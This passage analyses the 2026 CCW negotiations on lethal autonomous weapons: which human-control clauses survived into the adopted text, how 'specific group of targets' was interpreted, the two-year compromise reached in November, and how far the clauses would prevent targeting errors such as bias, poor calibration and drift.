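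States adopted the final report by consensus in September 2026. The meeting ended early on Saturday the 5th, but the official date is Friday the 4th because the Chair had asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline. The UN's disarmament office lists two earlier drafts, dated 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026), which help to show when clauses changed.

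Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the last changes to the text. The final text still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law, and it keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But states limited the text to international humanitarian law and cut references to ethics and to design and development, as well as the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

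In January, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the December draft had dropped those four requirements. They were back by June, and on 3 September the Chair tried to save them by adding an explanation of what each meant. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records him acknowledging that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms.

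It is harder to establish what happened to the clauses on human control, because informal bargaining over them continued until the last night. The table gives the most likely outcome for each clause.

| Clause in the December 2025 draft | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Probably survived. On 3 September the Chair split the clause that contained it, and kept both halves. |
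| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably survived. The July draft kept detailed measures on control, and Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the cuts. |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Survived, as paragraph 36D. |
| Restriction to military objects | Gone by July. |
| Legal reviews of weapons | Survived, as paragraph 37. |
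| Testing, so that people understand what the system can do and its likely effects | Survived in a weaker form. The effects must be capable of being understood. |
| Measures against biased data and automation bias | Safeguards on bias were still in the 3 September draft. |

The best evidence for paragraphs 36D and 37 is a statement Turkey made a few hours before the adoption, which referred to both. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week, where the Chair confirmed that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and judgment and lists measures for doing so.

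The Chair said that he now used "material" throughout the draft because "substantially" was ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer when applied to software. If a weapon lowers its decision threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 during a mission, an engineer might call that a routine adjustment, even though it could add many people to the weapon's list of targets.

### A specific group or a class

Paragraph 25 defines the weapons to which these rules apply. The definition covers weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening. A system still counts as autonomous if people have only set its potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people responsible have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

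Delegations asked what the last phrase meant. According to a United Nations transcript of the final evening, the Chair said it refers to a grouping, such as a particular military formation, that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If those people specify only a class, and the system decides which members to attack, the system still falls within the definition.

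Norway had given an example three days earlier, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members are together in space and time, even if nobody has picked out each tank. "Enemy vehicle" is a class. On Norway's reading, three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are also a class, at least for this purpose, and a weapon sent after all three would remain covered.

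The American directive makes a similar distinction, calling a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Lists are a harder case. Suppose software produces 500 names, an officer approves them together, and a munition searches a town for those people's phones. The officer's government could say that he had determined a specific group. The Chair's wording gives some grounds to disagree, because an officer who only accepted the software's scores has not really determined the group himself. Norway's interpretation requires the targets to be together, which would settle the matter, but the Chair did not repeat that requirement.

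A group can also change after people have chosen it. If an ambulance joins the convoy, the officer's decision no longer covers every vehicle in it. Several delegations therefore wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the moment or the circumstances of the attack. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target. China pointed out that operators of some weapons dating back to the First World War cannot know the moment of attack in advance. Singapore pointed out that people can only anticipate the circumstances of a future attack, not determine them. The Chair did not mention the proposed condition when he explained the text on the final evening.

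Sari criticises the definition on other grounds. The drafts described "functionally integrated" components, meaning ones that a weapon needs to operate, but the adopted text refers to components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he argues that this could cover networked sensors and analytical software simply because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review their legality, and it is unclear whether anyone intended that. Such reviews might be good for classification, since a neglected target database can do as much harm as a bad camera.

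Most of the cases of mistaken identity described so far would still fall outside the text, because a person chose the target. These include the strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car, Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, and apparently the Minab school. The final text lists both "identify" and "select", although Sari had warned in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that listing them separately might let a state avoid the definition by giving a person a nominal part in one function.

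### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its parties. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025, 42 countries called an earlier draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the decision needed consensus, so majority support was not enough.

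Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. States have two years to propose rules, which NPR reports could be legally binding or optional. According to Politico, as cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), states are to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and a group of governmental experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

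Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states continued the talks informally. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control.

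The United States proposed five more years of discussion, aimed only at optional guidelines. ThePrint, an Indian news site, had reported in March that the United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Turkey, Britain, Japan and South Korea also resisted binding rules.

In its September statement, Turkey said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that references to control did not require direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

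Austria, Brazil, Belgium and Ireland were among the states that wanted binding rules. Austria had said in September that another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. All four softened their positions in the last hours of the talks. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument", a term that could mean a binding or a non-binding document.

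The compromise keeps Russia and the United States in the process but gives each of them a veto over the result. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

### How far the clauses would prevent errors

The September text does little to resolve disputed labels. If a human must assess the legal obligations, someone will at least have to consider whether the cook in an armed group is a lawful target. The clause does not settle that question, and states disagree about what it requires the human to do. Sari, writing before the adoption, thought it could mean either that a human must be accountable for the assessment or that a human must carry out every part of it. He considers only the first reading workable, since nobody can confirm the individual target before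 activation. On that reading, a commander could be accountable for a legal test that an annotator applied a year earlier and never wrote down.

Legal reviews have the same limit. Turkey said that its reviews would follow its own obligations and that, as a state not party to Additional Protocol I, it did not accept the text as evidence of customary law. Two armies could therefore label the same 25 people differently, and both could pass their own reviews and comply.

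The December clause on bias in data sets might help prevent errors by careless annotators. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes that the Chair had replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with "prevent and mitigate". Dropping "detect" and "correct" was unfortunate, because developers often find labelling problems only after training. Even with those words, a government might not regard its own definition of a fighter as bias. The text also no longer requires traceability, which would have helped outsiders find out which definition an army had used.

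The limits on target types, area and duration are the most useful clauses for dealing with missing context. They let a commander rely on what people know about a place, such as whether civilians live there, when the weapon cannot sense it. But the clauses don't specify where to set the limits. An army that restricts its drones to "persons carrying rifles" has limited the type of target, but its drones would still attack herders who carry rifles. The restriction to military objects would have excluded that profile. It might not have excluded a pickup that soldiers had borrowed, because "military object" is not the treaty's term and a state could apply it to anything an army is using. The ICRC's wording, "military objectives by nature", is clearer.

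The text gives less attention to uncertain scores. It neither requires states to check a program's calibration nor sets a level of confidence, and it no longer contains the four requirements that Sari had regarded as the threshold for giving a machine any part of verification. It still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. A strict government could interpret this to mean, for instance, that users must know a score of 0.9 may mean a probability of only 16 per cent in a town with few fighters, while a less strict one could hand out a manual with the overall accuracy rate.

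The clause on mission parameters mainly prevents a weapon from changing its own target profile during a mission. It offers little protection against drift. If civilians return to an evacuated zone, the profile becomes wrong even though the parameters have not changed. The December draft also called for a new review when someone modifies a weapon in a way that significantly affects its targeting, but that would not cover this case either, because nobody has modified the weapon.

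Short missions in small areas would do more, if someone has checked the area recently. A way to switch the weapon off, another of the December measures, helps only if an operator learns of the change in time. A clause requiring states to recheck target profiles at set intervals would address drift directly. The experts who report in 2028 could add one without first settling who is a lawful target.
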